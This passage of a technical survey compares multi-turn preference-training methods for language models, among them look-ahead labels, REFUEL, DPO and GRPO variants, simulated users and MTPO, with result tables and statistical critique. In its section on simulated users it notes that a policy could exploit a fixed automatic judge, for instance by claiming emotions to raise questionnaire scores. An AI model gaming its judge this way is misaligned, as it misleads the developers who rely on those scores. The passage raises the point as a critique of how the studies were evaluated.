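Zhang and colleagues isolated the effect of the labels by training DPO models on the same pairs of clarifying questions and changing only which question counted as better. The data consist of real search queries with answers from several annotators, and each distinct answer stands for one simulated user. In one set of labels, a question scores high if, after the simulated users respond to it, the model gives many of them the answer they expected. The other set came from a reward model trained on 3.8 million single-turn preferences.

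The table gives F1 scores, which measure the overlap between the model's answers and the expected ones on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Labels used for DPO | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (supervised training only) | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Single-turn reward model | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Probability of the expected answers after the user's response | 27.2 | 35.9 | 31.5 |
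| Share of users who got the expected answer | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

All three models scored 4.4 to 5.6 points higher with labels from the final answers than with single-turn labels. With single-turn labels, DPO on Llama-3 did slightly worse than no preference training. Both kinds of label were applied to the same pairs of replies, so this is the cleanest evidence that the labels themselves matter.

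All these models ask a question every time. Zhang and colleagues also report models trained to choose between asking and answering, with ties broken in favour of answering. Those models asked in 56% to 61% of cases, and F1 fell to between 24 and 29. The Llama-2 version was right to answer directly 61.9% of the time, compared with 55.4% for random choices made at the same rate. But it agreed with human annotators about which queries were ambiguous only 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random choices. It seems to have learnt more about its own ability to answer than about which queries people find ambiguous.

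Asking also helped with queries that had only one correct answer. On these, Llama-2 scored 25.4 when it answered directly and 38.3 when it was trained on the best labels and asked first. Zhang and colleagues conclude that clarifying questions can help a model find correct answers in general. But the gain may also have come from the simulated user, which had access to the expected answer. Zhang and colleagues removed responses that contained the answer, but the remaining ones could still hint at it. A real person who wants to know who won a match can't give such hints, so they would exaggerate the benefit of asking. This matters less for comparing labels, because every model was tested with the same simulated user.

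ACT (Action-Based Contrastive Self-Training), from *Learning to Clarify* (2024), relies on data that already record whether the right move is to ask or to answer. The current policy writes a reply, and a classifier identifies which move it made. If the move is wrong, the reply becomes the rejected one without any simulation. If it is right, the conversation continues with a simulated user until the model gives an answer. The whole continuation then becomes the preferred side of the pair if the answer is good enough, and the rejected side if not.

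ACT thus uses look-ahead to judge how well the model asked or answered, but takes the decision to ask from the dataset. This reduces the amount of simulation needed, but someone has to annotate when the model should ask a question. The label also depends on a single continuation, so a helpful user can make a mediocre question look good.

### Looking several turns ahead

Wu and colleagues tested longer conversations in which a simulated user wants help with a document, a programming problem or a mathematics problem. They compared their trained models with Llama-3.1-8B, both with and without a prompt to ask questions and make suggestions. BLEU measures how closely the finished document resembles the user's goal document. The last column is a language-model judge's engagement score, averaged over the three tasks.

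| Model | Documents (BLEU) | Code passing tests (%) | Mathematics accuracy (%) | Interactivity (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.2 | 9.3 | 11.0 | 37 |
| With a proactive prompt | 35.0 | 11.0 | 12.5 | 47 |
| Imitation of high-scoring replies | 35.2 | 11.7 | 13.5 | 56 |
| PPO | 38.5 | 14.0 | 13.0 | 57 |
| Offline DPO | 36.4 | 12.3 | 15.5 | 60 |
| Online DPO | 36.8 | 13.0 | 16.5 | 68 |

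PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), a standard reinforcement-learning method, used the look-ahead scores directly as rewards and did best on documents and code. Online DPO did best on mathematics, so neither loss has a clear advantage.

The headline gain of 18.5% in task performance is the average of online DPO's relative improvements over the prompted model. The absolute gains are modest, at 1.8 BLEU points, 2 percentage points on code and 4 on mathematics. If the test included all 200 sampled mathematics problems, 4 points means eight more correct answers, which could be chance. Interactivity rose much more, but the training reward included a similar rating, and the judge's instructions describe a highly interactive assistant as one that asks all the relevant questions.

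On the document task, Wu and colleagues also compared look-ahead scores with three kinds of immediate score, based on helpfulness, task success, or task success together with length and engagement. All three did worse than look-ahead on document quality, conversation length and interactivity. Longer look-ahead generally helped, but they settled on two turns to limit the cost.

The DPO model trained on coding conversations was also tested on ambiguous and clear questions about short texts, and it asked for clarification more often on both. It asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, compared with 16% for the untrained model, but it answered only 72% of the clear questions directly, down from 90%.

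Baruch, Butman and colleagues (2026) also compared training with and without look-ahead in *Preference Tree Optimization*. They trained Llama-2-7B as a counsellor in motivational interviewing, a technique for helping people change their behaviour. GPT-3.5 played 96 patients who wanted to stop smoking or lose weight and differed in age, cooperativeness and earlier attempts. At each turn the model wrote several replies, and GPT-3.5 rated each resulting branch of the conversation with questionnaires about the patient's satisfaction and relationship with the counsellor. GPT-3.5 gave the rating immediately after the reply in one version, which is ordinary turn-level DPO, and after five more messages in the other.

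They trained both versions for seven rounds. The untrained model's average score was 3.45. Without look-ahead, the score peaked at 3.78 in the fourth round and ended at 3.57. With look-ahead, the score was higher in every round and rose, with small dips, to 3.98 in the last.

Baruch and colleagues compared the best model of each kind and found no significant difference in the overall score (p = 0.08), although the relationship score differed (p = 0.03). Choosing the best round favours the version whose results fluctuated. In the final round the gap was 0.42, too large to attribute to the choice of test conversations. But each series of rounds is one continuous training run, so the seven comparisons aren't independent, and a second run might turn out differently. Baruch and colleagues leave open "whether and why" deeper look-ahead helps in this domain.

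### Predicting the outcome instead of simulating it

A separate model can learn to predict Q-values from past conversations, so training needs no simulated user. Jiang and colleagues do this in rounds. They deploy the current policy, record complete conversations and their outcomes, and train a model to predict the final reward from each history and reply. They then use GRPO to train the policy to write replies with high predicted values, and deploy the improved policy to collect the next batch of conversations.

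The experiments tested the method on six kinds of negotiation, with Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct as the trained policy and an unchanged copy of it as the partner. Each of four rounds used 400 conversations. Every additional turn reduced the reward by 10%.

One comparison method used GRPO with only the immediate reward for each reply, so only closing a deal earned credit. Another used KTO's ordinary loss and labelled every reply good if the negotiation ended in agreement and bad if it didn't. This look-ahead label probably takes the least computation, because the only continuation it uses is the conversation that took place. The table gives average rewards on new scenarios.

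| Negotiation | Starting model | GRPO, immediate reward | KTO, outcome labels | GRPO, predicted Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selling an item | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| Splitting money | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| Dividing objects | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Sharing camping supplies | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Agreeing a job offer | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| Agreeing project terms | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

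Predicted Q-values performed best in five of the six tasks. Their lead over immediate rewards was largest when the parties had several things to trade, and almost disappeared when they negotiated only a price. In some of the more complex tasks, the policy learnt to concede issues worth less to it in exchange for gains elsewhere, although this strategy was not directly rewarded.

KTO improved on the starting model everywhere and won clearly on camping supplies, the task where the starting model reached agreement least often, about two thirds of the time. Labels that reward agreement itself may be more useful there. Llama-3.2-3B started at 0.02 on the same task. KTO raised it to 0.23, while using predicted Q-values raised it to only 0.06. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a starting model that succeeds often enough to learn from.

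These scores come from each method's best training round. By the fourth round, the Q-value method had dropped from 0.65 to 0.51 on project terms, below KTO's 0.60. The experiments support the theorem's practical value for GRPO, but the case for DPO with predicted Q-values is still theoretical.

### Noise and cost

The earlier example of asking a question or answering at once shows how much averaging a label may need. Asking earned 10 with probability 0.55 and otherwise 0, while answering always earned 6, so answering was better by 0.5 on average. Suppose the reply with the higher average over its sampled continuations is labelled as preferred. With one continuation, asking wins 55% of the comparisons. With three, it wins 57.5%, because two successes out of three already average 6.7. With ten, it wins about 39%, counting a tie as half a win, so the labels then favour the better reply.

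Probabilistic labels need fewer continuations. If a Bradley-Terry rater compares averages of three continuations, DPO fits a difference of −0.18 in this example, which has the right sign but is too small in magnitude.

Choosing the best and worst of several noisy scores also makes the replies look more different than they are. In Wu and colleagues' coding data, preferred replies averaged 0.49 and rejected ones 0.21, a gap of 0.28. If two replies were equally good and each one's average score had a standard error of 0.2, the higher score would still lead by 0.23 on average. Baruch and colleagues, who simulate only one continuation per reply, discard pairs with a gap below 0.1. This removes near-ties but keeps pairs in which one reply won by a wide margin through luck.

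We also can't learn how a reply would work for other users by sampling more continuations with the same user. In the football example, labels made for one user at a time would favour guessing whenever the guess suited that user. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by averaging over users with different intentions before assigning the label. Wu and colleagues fix one goal for all the continuations of a reply, which probably matters less in their tasks because a model is unlikely to guess a whole document correctly.

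Each of these precautions increases the computation needed to produce a label. With Wu and colleagues' settings, each candidate needs up to twelve simulated messages and three scores, so comparing two candidates takes up to 24 messages, whereas an immediate label needs none. Their training sets contain around 2,500 turns per task, so comparing two candidates at every turn would take up to about 60,000 messages.

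### How far to trust simulated users

Wu and colleagues instruct their simulated user to begin with vague requests, save effort and occasionally make mistakes. In the document task, it can also see the finished document it is supposed to want. It therefore withholds information at first but can nearly always supply it when asked, which favors asking questions. Real users may not know what they want until they see a draft, or may leave when they get a question instead of an answer. The penalty on tokens represents impatience, but the developers choose its size.

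A policy may also overfit to one user simulator. To guard against this, Zhang and colleagues simulated the user with a small trained model when making labels and with GPT-4 when testing. *CollabLLM* used GPT-4o-mini for both.

Baruch and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to play the patients, supply the labels and score the final test. They argue that sharing a model isn't the main danger, because a policy can exploit any fixed automatic judge. That is true, but when the same judge is used for training and testing, exploiting its errors also raises the test score. Several questionnaire items concern whether the counsellor shared its feelings or let the patient know when it was happy or sad, so a model could gain points by claiming emotions. The judge's scores correlated only moderately with human ratings.

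Jiang and colleagues' method could use recordings of real users, which would avoid these problems. Their own experiments had simulated partners, however.

### Judging a whole conversation

Many conversations have no reference answer or test to run, so a general judge or a reward model has to score the continuations. Most preference datasets contain pairs that differ only in the last reply, so they give a reward model few examples in which one conversation is better because of something said earlier. Look-ahead depends on scoring that kind of difference correctly.

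In *MUSIC*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to fill this gap with artificial pairs. They had Gemini 1.5 Pro continue part of an existing conversation in two ways, playing both the user and the assistant for up to five more turns. The assistant answered normally in one continuation, while in the other a hidden instruction made it answer, at every turn, a slightly different request from the one the user had made. They added about 31,000 such pairs to 73,000 ordinary ones and trained a 9-billion-parameter reward model on the mixture.

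To test it, they had an assistant write two, four or eight candidate replies at each of three turns, and used the reward model to choose which one to continue from. Gemini 1.5 Pro consistently preferred the conversations produced with the new reward model to those produced with one trained only on the ordinary pairs. On RewardBench, which consists mainly of single-turn comparisons, accuracy rose from 85.7% to 87.2%. Most of the gain came from reasoning questions, while accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 91.9% to 91.6%.

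Adding multi-turn pairs seems to help, but the evidence is indirect. The same model wrote the additional training conversations and judged the results, and no humans checked either. The artificial fault is also simple, so a reward model can learn from it to detect replies that miss the user's request without learning to identify an early question that made the rest of the conversation succeed.

### A test with people

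Among these researchers, only Wu and colleagues report a test in which people talked to the trained model. They recruited 201 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to write a blog post, a story or a personal statement over at least eight turns. Each person worked with one of three assistants without knowing which: Llama-3.1-8B without further training, the same model with the proactive prompt, or a model trained on look-ahead labels.

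With the trained model, 56.9% of people scored their document at least 9 out of 10, compared with 39.3% with the untrained one. The headline 17.6% increase in satisfaction is this gap in percentage points. The share who found the assistant highly engaging was 63.8% with the trained model and 42.6% with the untrained one. With roughly 60 to 70 people per assistant, each gap has a standard error of about 9 points, so the first is borderline and the second somewhat clearer. People also finished 10.4% faster with the trained model than with the untrained one, and 15.6% faster than with the prompted one, which tended to ask unnecessary questions. Some users of the trained model still complained that it asked for information they had already given.

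These results make it less likely that the training taught the model to do well only with simulated users. They don't separate the effect of look-ahead from the effects of other parts of the training, because none of the participants used a model trained on immediate scores, and that comparison has been made only with simulated users.

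## Should the model train on recorded conversations or on its own?

Look-ahead labels improve the judgement of a reply but don't determine where the history before it comes from. Most training sets use recorded histories, in which another model wrote the earlier replies. The alternative is to let the current policy talk to a simulated user and train on the resulting conversations. Gao and colleagues' regression method, REFUEL ("regressing the relative future"), does this. Their study compares it with four other choices of training data. Training on the policy's own conversations gave better results, by a few points on average and mostly from the third turn on. Chance and conversation length may explain part of that lead. A later study found that the advantage can reverse when the simulated user in training behaves differently from the one in the test.

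### How far covariate shift can go

Suppose the recorded conversations come from a model that always asks which sport the user means by "football", while the policy in training sometimes guesses and gets it wrong. Its next history then contains a wrong answer and a complaint, unlike any recorded conversation. Training may have made the policy very good at replying after a clarifying question, but that doesn't help it respond to the complaint. If it responds badly, the third turn will be even further from anything in the data.

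Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, calculate how much this can matter. Let ε_t be the average difference at turn t between the reply probabilities of the new policy and those of the model that wrote the data, measured on the recorded histories and added up over all possible replies. Let R be the largest reward or penalty that one turn can earn. Over H turns, the total rewards of the two models then differ by at most

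R · ( H · ε₁ + (H − 1) · ε₂ + … + 1 · ε_H )

A difference at the first turn counts H times because it can affect the reward at every turn. If ε is 0.1 at every turn and R is 1, the limit is 1.5 for five turns and 5.5 for ten.

Wang and colleagues conclude that errors compound quadratically, but this depends on earning a reward at every turn. In their experiments and those of Gao and colleagues, only the finished conversation earns a reward. The same proof then gives a limit of R · (ε₁ + … + ε_H), which is 0.5 for five turns and 1.0 for ten, so doubling the length of the conversation only doubles the limit. The limit also applies to improvements, since a policy can't outperform the model that wrote the data without departing from it. The theorem therefore gives only the most harm that covariate shift could do, and the actual harm has to be measured in experiments.

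### Five choices of training data

Gao and colleagues vary where the history comes from, who wrote the competing replies and which reply the training changes.

| Setting | Source of the history | The two competing replies | Trained reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-turn offline | recorded conversation | recorded | the last |
| Last-turn mixed | recorded conversation | new, from the current policy | the last |
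| Last-turn online | current policy and simulated user | new, from the current policy | the last |
| Every-turn mixed | recorded conversation, up to a random turn | new, from the current policy | the one at that turn |
| Every-turn online (REFUEL) | current policy and simulated user, up to a random turn | new, from the current policy | the one at that turn |

In the two every-turn settings, both conversations continue to the end after the competing replies, so the score is a look-ahead label based on one continuation. An every-turn offline setting would need pairs of recorded conversations that branch at an early turn and both run to the end, which ordinary datasets rarely contain.

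A reward model scores the finished conversations in every setting. Besides DPO and REBEL, the comparison includes RLOO (REINFORCE Leave-One-Out), a reinforcement-learning method that samples several replies and compares each one's reward with the average reward of the others. Gao and colleagues left out PPO because it trains an additional network to predict the value of each history, which takes a lot of memory.

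### The REFUEL algorithm

One round of REFUEL goes as follows.

1. Take an opening message from the dataset. Draw a number of turns H between 1 and 5, and a turn h between 1 and H.
2. Let the current policy talk to the simulated user for H turns.
3. Go back to turn h, keep everything said before it, and have the policy write a second reply at that point.
4. Continue the conversation from the second reply until turn H.
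5. Score both complete conversations with the reward model.
6. Collect such pairs for the whole dataset and train the policy on them. The next round starts from the updated policy.

The loss for one pair is

( gap / η − [ r(first conversation) − r(second conversation) ] )²

This is REBEL's loss, with the rewards of whole conversations and the gap taken between the two replies at turn h. Later replies affect the rewards, but this pair doesn't train the model on them.

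The parameter η controls how far a difference in reward moves the policy. In the football example, asking which sport the user means scored 0.35 higher on average than guessing, so at η = 10 the fitted gap would be 3.5. A single pair can give a very different target. If the guess happens to be right, guessing scores 1 and asking scores 0.9, so the target is −1. In their main experiment, Gao and colleagues used η = 100 in the first round and 10 in the second, so the same difference in reward gave a target one-tenth as large in the second round.

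Developers can easily return a language model to an earlier turn by giving it the first part of the transcript again, but a person who has read the first reply can't forget it. REFUEL therefore depends on a simulated user, at least in this form.

The second conversation also reduces noise. Gao and colleagues show that, for small updates, its reward serves as a baseline for the first conversation's reward, much as in RLOO. If both conversations start from a hard question, both will probably score low, and subtracting one reward from the other mostly removes the effect of the question.

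### What the theory guarantees

Gao and colleagues prove that, after T rounds, at least one of the policies REFUEL has produced comes close to any comparison policy that the training conversations cover. Leaving out constants, its average reward falls short by at most

H / √T + H · √( C_s · C_y · ε )

The first term shrinks as the number of rounds grows. In the second term, ε is the mean squared error of the regression on the policy's own conversations. C_s is the largest factor by which the comparison policy reaches a history more often than the current policy, and C_y is the corresponding factor for single replies. The comparison policy counts as covered if both factors are finite in every round.

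Coverage is a demanding condition. If the current policy never asks a clarifying question, its training data never includes the histories that follow one. C_s is then infinite for any policy that does ask, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that REFUEL will match that policy. Even when C_s is finite, it can grow quickly with the length of the conversation. The user's probabilities cancel from the ratio, but the ratios between the two policies' reply probabilities multiply across turns. If the comparison policy is three times as likely as the current one to give each of the four replies before the fifth turn, it is 81 times as likely to reach that fifth-turn history. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that REFUEL can't be expected to match the best possible policy, because it doesn't explore deliberately.

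Fitting differences spares the policy from having to represent how good each history is. Gao and colleagues illustrate this with two replies that both earn a reward of 1, and a linear model whose predictions for the two are always equal and opposite. The model can't predict 1 for both, but it can exactly predict the difference between their rewards, which is zero.

However, the guarantee applies only loosely to the experiments. The theorem assumes that training starts from a policy that picks replies uniformly at random, but the experiments start from a finished chat model. The main experiment also ran for only two rounds, so the first term had barely shrunk.

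### Results with a simulated user

In the main experiment, Gao and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-it on conversations that began with prompts from UltraInteract, a dataset of complex reasoning tasks. Llama-3.1-70B-it played the user, with instructions to read the conversation so far and ask the next question. Unlike the simulated users in *CollabLLM*, it had no hidden goal and no information to withhold. The experiment therefore tests how well a model handles follow-up questions more than whether it asks good questions itself.

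For the test, each trained model held 500 five-turn conversations with the same simulated user. GPT-4 compared these conversations with those of the original Llama-3-8B-it, so a win rate of 50% means no improvement. The table gives win rates in percent, averaged over the five turns.

| Training data | RLOO | DPO | REBEL's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-turn offline | 46.4 | 45.8 | 46.7 |
| Last-turn mixed | 44.3 | 51.6 | 51.5 |
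| Last-turn online | 48.0 | 53.7 | 54.2 |
| Every-turn mixed | 50.2 | 52.7 | 54.2 |
| Every-turn online | — | — | 56.6 (REFUEL) |

With offline data, all three methods scored below 50%, meaning GPT-4 preferred the untrained model. Replacing recorded replies with new ones gave DPO and REBEL their largest gains, raising their averages by 5.9 and 4.8 points respectively. Replacing the recorded histories as well added another 2.0 and 2.7 points. The offline dataset was also about three times as large as the others, and 77% of its conversations had only one turn, so some of the first gain may be due to these differences.

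The last column shows the effect of the histories most clearly, because the loss stays the same throughout. Last-turn mixed training reaches 51.5%. Online histories alone add 2.7 points to that, and so does training replies at every turn. REFUEL does both and gains 5.1 points, so each change seems to help on its own, and their effects seem nearly additive.

The fourth combination, DPO trained on REFUEL's data, is missing. REFUEL is 2.9 points ahead of the best DPO version, but the two differ in both their loss and which replies they train. Gao and colleagues note that other single-turn losses could use the same branching conversations. A DPO run on those conversations would have shown how much REFUEL's squared loss contributes.

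They also claim that methods with online histories consistently outperform those with recorded ones. This holds for all three methods when only the source of the history changes, from last-turn mixed to last-turn online data. It doesn't hold for every pair of results. RLOO did better with every-turn mixed data (50.2%) than with last-turn online data (48.0%), and REBEL did equally well with both, but these comparisons also change which reply is trained.

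None of these gaps is large compared with the sampling error. A win rate from 500 conversations has a standard error of about 2.2 points. For an average over five turns, the standard error is between 1.0 and 2.2 points, depending on how strongly the verdicts within a conversation are correlated. REFUEL's 2.4-point lead over last-turn online REBEL could therefore be due to chance. The agreement among the three methods is better evidence for online histories than any single gap, although their results aren't fully independent because every method was compared with the same model.

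### The pattern from turn to turn

If covariate shift matters, its effect should grow as the conversation goes on. At the first turn, the history contains only the user's opening message, which is the same whether the data are recorded or new.

| Model | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, last-turn online | 56.8 | 52.2 | 53.0 | 54.0 | 52.4 |
| DPO, every-turn mixed | 57.4 | 54.6 | 51.6 | 50.8 | 49.2 |
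| REBEL, last-turn mixed | 60.0 | 51.2 | 51.6 | 46.4 | 48.4 |
| REBEL, last-turn online | 55.2 | 51.6 | 54.2 | 52.4 | 57.8 |
| REBEL, every-turn mixed | 58.3 | 53.2 | 53.8 | 51.0 | 54.6 |
| REFUEL, first round | 54.6 | 53.6 | 57.8 | 56.2 | 59.4 |
| REFUEL, second round | 55.2 | 53.4 | 58.8 | 57.2 | 58.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-it | 70.4 | 66.4 | 61.0 | 53.0 | 55.4 |

The pattern broadly fits. Last-turn mixed REBEL has the highest first-turn score of the trained models, then drops by nearly 12 points. REFUEL starts lower and gains about 3 to 5 points by the fifth turn. RLOO fits less well. With every-turn mixed data it falls from 56.2% to 47.8%, but its last-turn online version stays between 46% and 50% and never clearly beats the untrained model.

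At the fifth turn, REFUEL scores 58.6% to 59.4%, only slightly above last-turn online REBEL at 57.8%. These results therefore don't show that training earlier replies improves the end of a five-turn conversation when the histories are online. REFUEL's lead over last-turn online REBEL is larger at turns three and four, around 4 points.

Gao and colleagues emphasise that their 8-billion-parameter model outperforms Llama-3.1-70B-it in long conversations. Its lead at turns four and five is 3 to 4 points, which is again close to what chance could produce. The larger model is far ahead in the first two turns and has a higher average, 61.2%.

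The win rates also reflect GPT-4's preference, which may have little to do with correctness. Gao and colleagues reproduce conversations in which the user asks for the smallest number of square tiles needed to cover an 8.47 m by 7.77 m floor. The largest tile that fits exactly in both directions has 7 cm sides, so the answer is 13,431. REFUEL's model gives 933, and the other four models first give 866, 9, 111 and 840. Gao and colleagues use the example to show that REFUEL's later replies are shorter and repeat fewer calculations, and it does show this. A model can evidently learn to build on its earlier replies without getting better at solving the problem, though this is only one example.

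### Did the online conversations help because they were longer?

The online and recorded data differ in length as well as origin. About 20% of the online conversations had five turns, compared with about 3% in the mixed settings, where more than half had only one. Last-turn online REBEL therefore trained on fifth-turn replies about six times as often as last-turn mixed REBEL. That difference alone could explain its better results late in the conversation.

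The same explanation works less well for REFUEL. A fifth of its conversations have five turns, but training picks one turn at random from each, so only about 4% of the replies it trains on come from the fifth turn. That is close to the 3% for last-turn mixed REBEL, yet REFUEL scores 10 points higher at that turn. Longer conversations could still have helped indirectly, because they let the reward for an early reply reflect more of what followed. A mixed run with the same distribution of conversation lengths as the online data would have separated the two effects.

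Conversation length also affects the choice between the methods. In an appendix, Gao and colleagues weight the win rate at each turn by the share of training conversations that had that many turns. This reduces REFUEL's lead over every-turn mixed REBEL to 0.7 points (56.6% against 55.9%). However, they take each method's weights from its own training data. If both methods use the weights from the mixed data, REFUEL's figure falls to about 55.5%, slightly below REBEL's. Recorded histories seem to work just as well for users who mostly ask one or two questions, so online training looks worthwhile mainly when conversations regularly go past the second turn.

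### Results with pre-set user messages

In a second experiment, Gao and colleagues used the datasets' recorded user messages, in their original order, instead of a simulated user. The policy's replies therefore do not affect what the user says next, but each later reply still follows the policy's own earlier replies. In this experiment, "online" means that the histories combine recorded user messages with the current policy's replies.

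This experiment used a different reward model, trained only the last four layers of the network, and updated the policy after every 32 examples instead of once per pass through the data. GPT-4 judged 500 whole conversations from each dataset against the untrained model, as before. The table gives win rates in percent.

| Training | Anthropic HH | UltraInteract |
|---|---|---|
| RLOO, last-turn mixed | 74.5 | 67.2 |
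| RLOO, last-turn online | 75.0 | 70.2 |
| RLOO, every-turn mixed | 76.2 | 33.3 |
| REBEL, last-turn mixed | 79.6 | 70.4 |
| REBEL, last-turn online | 80.2 | 73.4 |
| REBEL, every-turn mixed | 78.6 | 34.4 |
| REFUEL | 82.8 | 79.6 |

REFUEL again did best. Its lead over last-turn online REBEL on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data is about one standard error and could easily be chance. On UltraInteract the lead is 6.2 points, a little over two standard errors, and is the strongest single result for REFUEL. Last-turn training again did slightly better with online histories than with mixed ones in every comparison, by 0.5 to 3 points.

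On UltraInteract, every-turn mixed training with either REBEL or RLOO made the model much worse than it was before training. Gao and colleagues don't explain this. The cause can't be specific to REBEL's loss, because RLOO failed in the same way. GPT-4's judging isn't the cause either, since the reward model's average scores also fell, to about −0.26, while every other version scored between 0.78 and 0.93. The policy also hadn't drifted unusually far from the starting model. The KL divergence was 61 for every-turn mixed REBEL and 63 for the last-turn online version, which won 73.4% of its comparisons.

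The pre-set messages may be part of the explanation. In one conversation from the appendix, the model answers a problem about a cyclist's speed. In the next message, the user, who was originally replying to a different model, criticises the fourth step for assuming two hours of travel at both speeds and the fifth for counting three hours between noon and 1 pm. The model's answer contains neither mistake. The trained model apologises anyway and gives another wrong answer.

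In every-turn mixed training, messages like this come after the reply being judged, so the reward depends partly on how the policy reacts to misplaced criticism. Every-turn mixed training worked well on the same dataset when a simulated user responded to what the policy had written. But REFUEL had the highest win rate despite training on equally misplaced messages, and on Anthropic's data every-turn mixed REBEL was only a point behind the last-turn mixed version. The pre-set messages therefore can't fully explain the collapse, and a technical fault in those two runs remains possible. Either way, the collapse is poor evidence about recorded histories in general.

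### A later test with two simulated users

Wang and colleagues also compared training on recorded histories with training on the policy's own conversations, but they used a different model (Gemma-3-4B) and training method (GRPO) from the REFUEL experiments. In one task, the model worked with a user to improve a document. In the other, it helped a simulated student solve a difficult mathematics problem. Conversations could last up to seven turns, and only the final result earned a reward.

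They held new conversations with two versions of the simulated user. The first was Qwen2.5-7B, instructed to behave like a person. The second was the same model after further training on conversations in which a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, had played the user. The table gives averages over three test runs.

| Training of Gemma-3-4B | Documents (BLEU) | Mathematics accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.2 | 82.3 |
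| Offline DPO with look-ahead labels | 33.1 | 82.3 |
| GRPO, recorded histories | 33.8 | 85.0 |
| GRPO, own conversations, first simulated user | 26.1 | 89.3 |
| GRPO, own conversations, second simulated user | 34.6 | 91.5 |

In mathematics, training on the policy's own conversations gave higher accuracy than training on recorded ones with either simulated user. The 4.3-point gain with the first user is uncertain, because accuracy varied by more than 3 points between runs and the test has only 200 problems. On documents, training on the policy's own conversations with the first user scored nearly 8 points lower than training on recorded histories, and left the model worse than before training. This contradicts Wang and colleagues' statement that interactive training consistently outperforms training on recorded histories, which their results support only for the second simulated user.

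They don't explain the decline on documents, but they warn in general that simulated users guided only by instructions tend to accept wrong answers or reveal parts of the correct one. Revealing the answer seems more likely to matter here. The reward measured how closely the final document matched the target, so the user's approval didn't affect it, but the simulated user could see the target text. A policy that learnt to rely on hints from this user would do badly with one that gave fewer.

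Wang and colleagues present the second simulated user as closer to human behaviour, but it learnt from Qwen3-235B, the same model that played the user in the test and judged the mathematics answers. The experiment therefore shows that training works better when the simulated user resembles the one in the test, but not that either resembles a person.

The recorded histories also came from conversations with Qwen3-235B, so their replies were out of date, although they contained the right kind of user. New conversations with the first simulated user fixed the replies but had the wrong kind of user, which did more damage on documents. This result is consistent with Wang and colleagues' proof that errors in the simulated user accumulate over the turns in the same way as differences between policies. Training on the policy's own conversations therefore removes the covariate shift caused by out-of-date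 replies, but can introduce more if the simulated user is inaccurate.

The offline DPO row is for a model trained with a reproduction of *CollabLLM*'s method, and it barely improved on the untrained model. Wang and colleagues conclude that a policy needs experience from its own conversations, but the comparison with GRPO doesn't establish this, because it changes the training method as well as the data. GRPO with recorded histories also lacks that experience, yet it gained 1.6 BLEU points and 2.7 points of accuracy. In *CollabLLM*'s own experiments, online DPO did better than offline DPO on all three tasks, but by a point or less.

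### The cost of new conversations

Training on new conversations takes more computation than training on recorded ones. With REFUEL's settings, an average pair needs five replies from the policy and three messages from the 70-billion-parameter simulated user. Each REFUEL round has roughly 64,000 pairs, so it needs about 190,000 user messages. Last-turn mixed training needs only two replies per pair and no user messages. Methods that sample a whole group of replies at every turn need even more computation than REFUEL, and *MAPO*, which trains models for conversations such as emotional support, says that doing this naively takes a prohibitive amount.

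Some developers have the model hold full conversations during training despite the extra compute. *MIMESIS* (2026) first trains a simulated user, then freezes it and has the agent hold groups of complete conversations with it for GRPO. Jiang and colleagues' method is a compromise that takes less compute and suits products that already have users. It trains on recordings of the deployed policy, so the histories are never more than one round out of date.

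*DRIFT* challenges the need for new conversations more directly. It samples all its conversations in advance from a fixed reference policy, gives each a weight based on its reward, and trains the model to imitate them in proportion to their weights. According to its abstract, this matches or exceeds multi-turn reinforcement learning and is as simple as ordinary supervised training. The idea is plausible because each weight applies to the whole conversation, including its history, so histories that a better policy would reach more often count for more. But this works only if the reference policy reaches those histories, the same coverage condition that limits REFUEL.

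An unpredictable user could also distort the weights. Under a KL penalty, the standard weight is exp( reward / β ), which grows steeply with the reward. Take the earlier choice between a question that earns 10 with probability 0.55 and otherwise nothing, and an answer that always earns 6. The answer earns 0.5 more on average, but at β = 1 conversations with a question have an average weight of about 12,100, and those with an immediate answer have a weight of 403. If the reference policy chose each reply half the time, the imitating model would ask in about 97% of conversations, while the optimal policy under the same penalty would ask in 38%. Weighting whole conversations this way therefore has the same problem with luck as M-DPO, and a fixed set of conversations is safest where the user, or the tool in the user's place, responds predictably.

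## How do the extensions compare with other methods built for many turns?

Dedicated multi-turn methods are designed for a sequence of replies with user turns in between, instead of adapting a loss meant for single replies. Several have beaten multi-turn versions of DPO in direct tests. But in most of those tests, the dedicated method also had more recently generated replies or extra information, so the margin can't be attributed to the algorithm alone.

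### How MTPO works

*Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) introduces MTPO (Multi-turn Preference Optimization), a Markov-game method for conversations. MTPO learns from preferences between two finished conversations that began with the same prompt, and it doesn't assume that a hidden reward explains those preferences. Like online IPO, it aims for a Nash equilibrium, where no other policy does better against the learned policy than a copy of that policy does.

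To improve single replies, MTPO needs a Q-value based on preferences. For a reply y to a history s, and an opposing policy π′, the definition is

Q(s, y) = average of [ P(finished conversation beats one by π′) − β · (KL penalties from this turn on) ]

The opponent's conversation starts from the opening prompt, not from s. If both sides continued from a history that began with a poor reply by the policy, the policy would still win half the comparisons against itself, so the results would not show that the history was a bad one to reach. Comparing against complete conversations restores the information that cancels out of DPO's loss.

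Each round of MTPO goes as follows.

1. The current policy π plays against itself, so π′ = π.
2. The method finds the Q-value of each reply at each history.
3. It updates the policy at every history by the rule below, and the next round starts from the new policy.

new π(y | s) is proportional to π_ref(y | s)^(ηβ) · π(y | s)^(1−ηβ) · exp( η · Q(s, y) )

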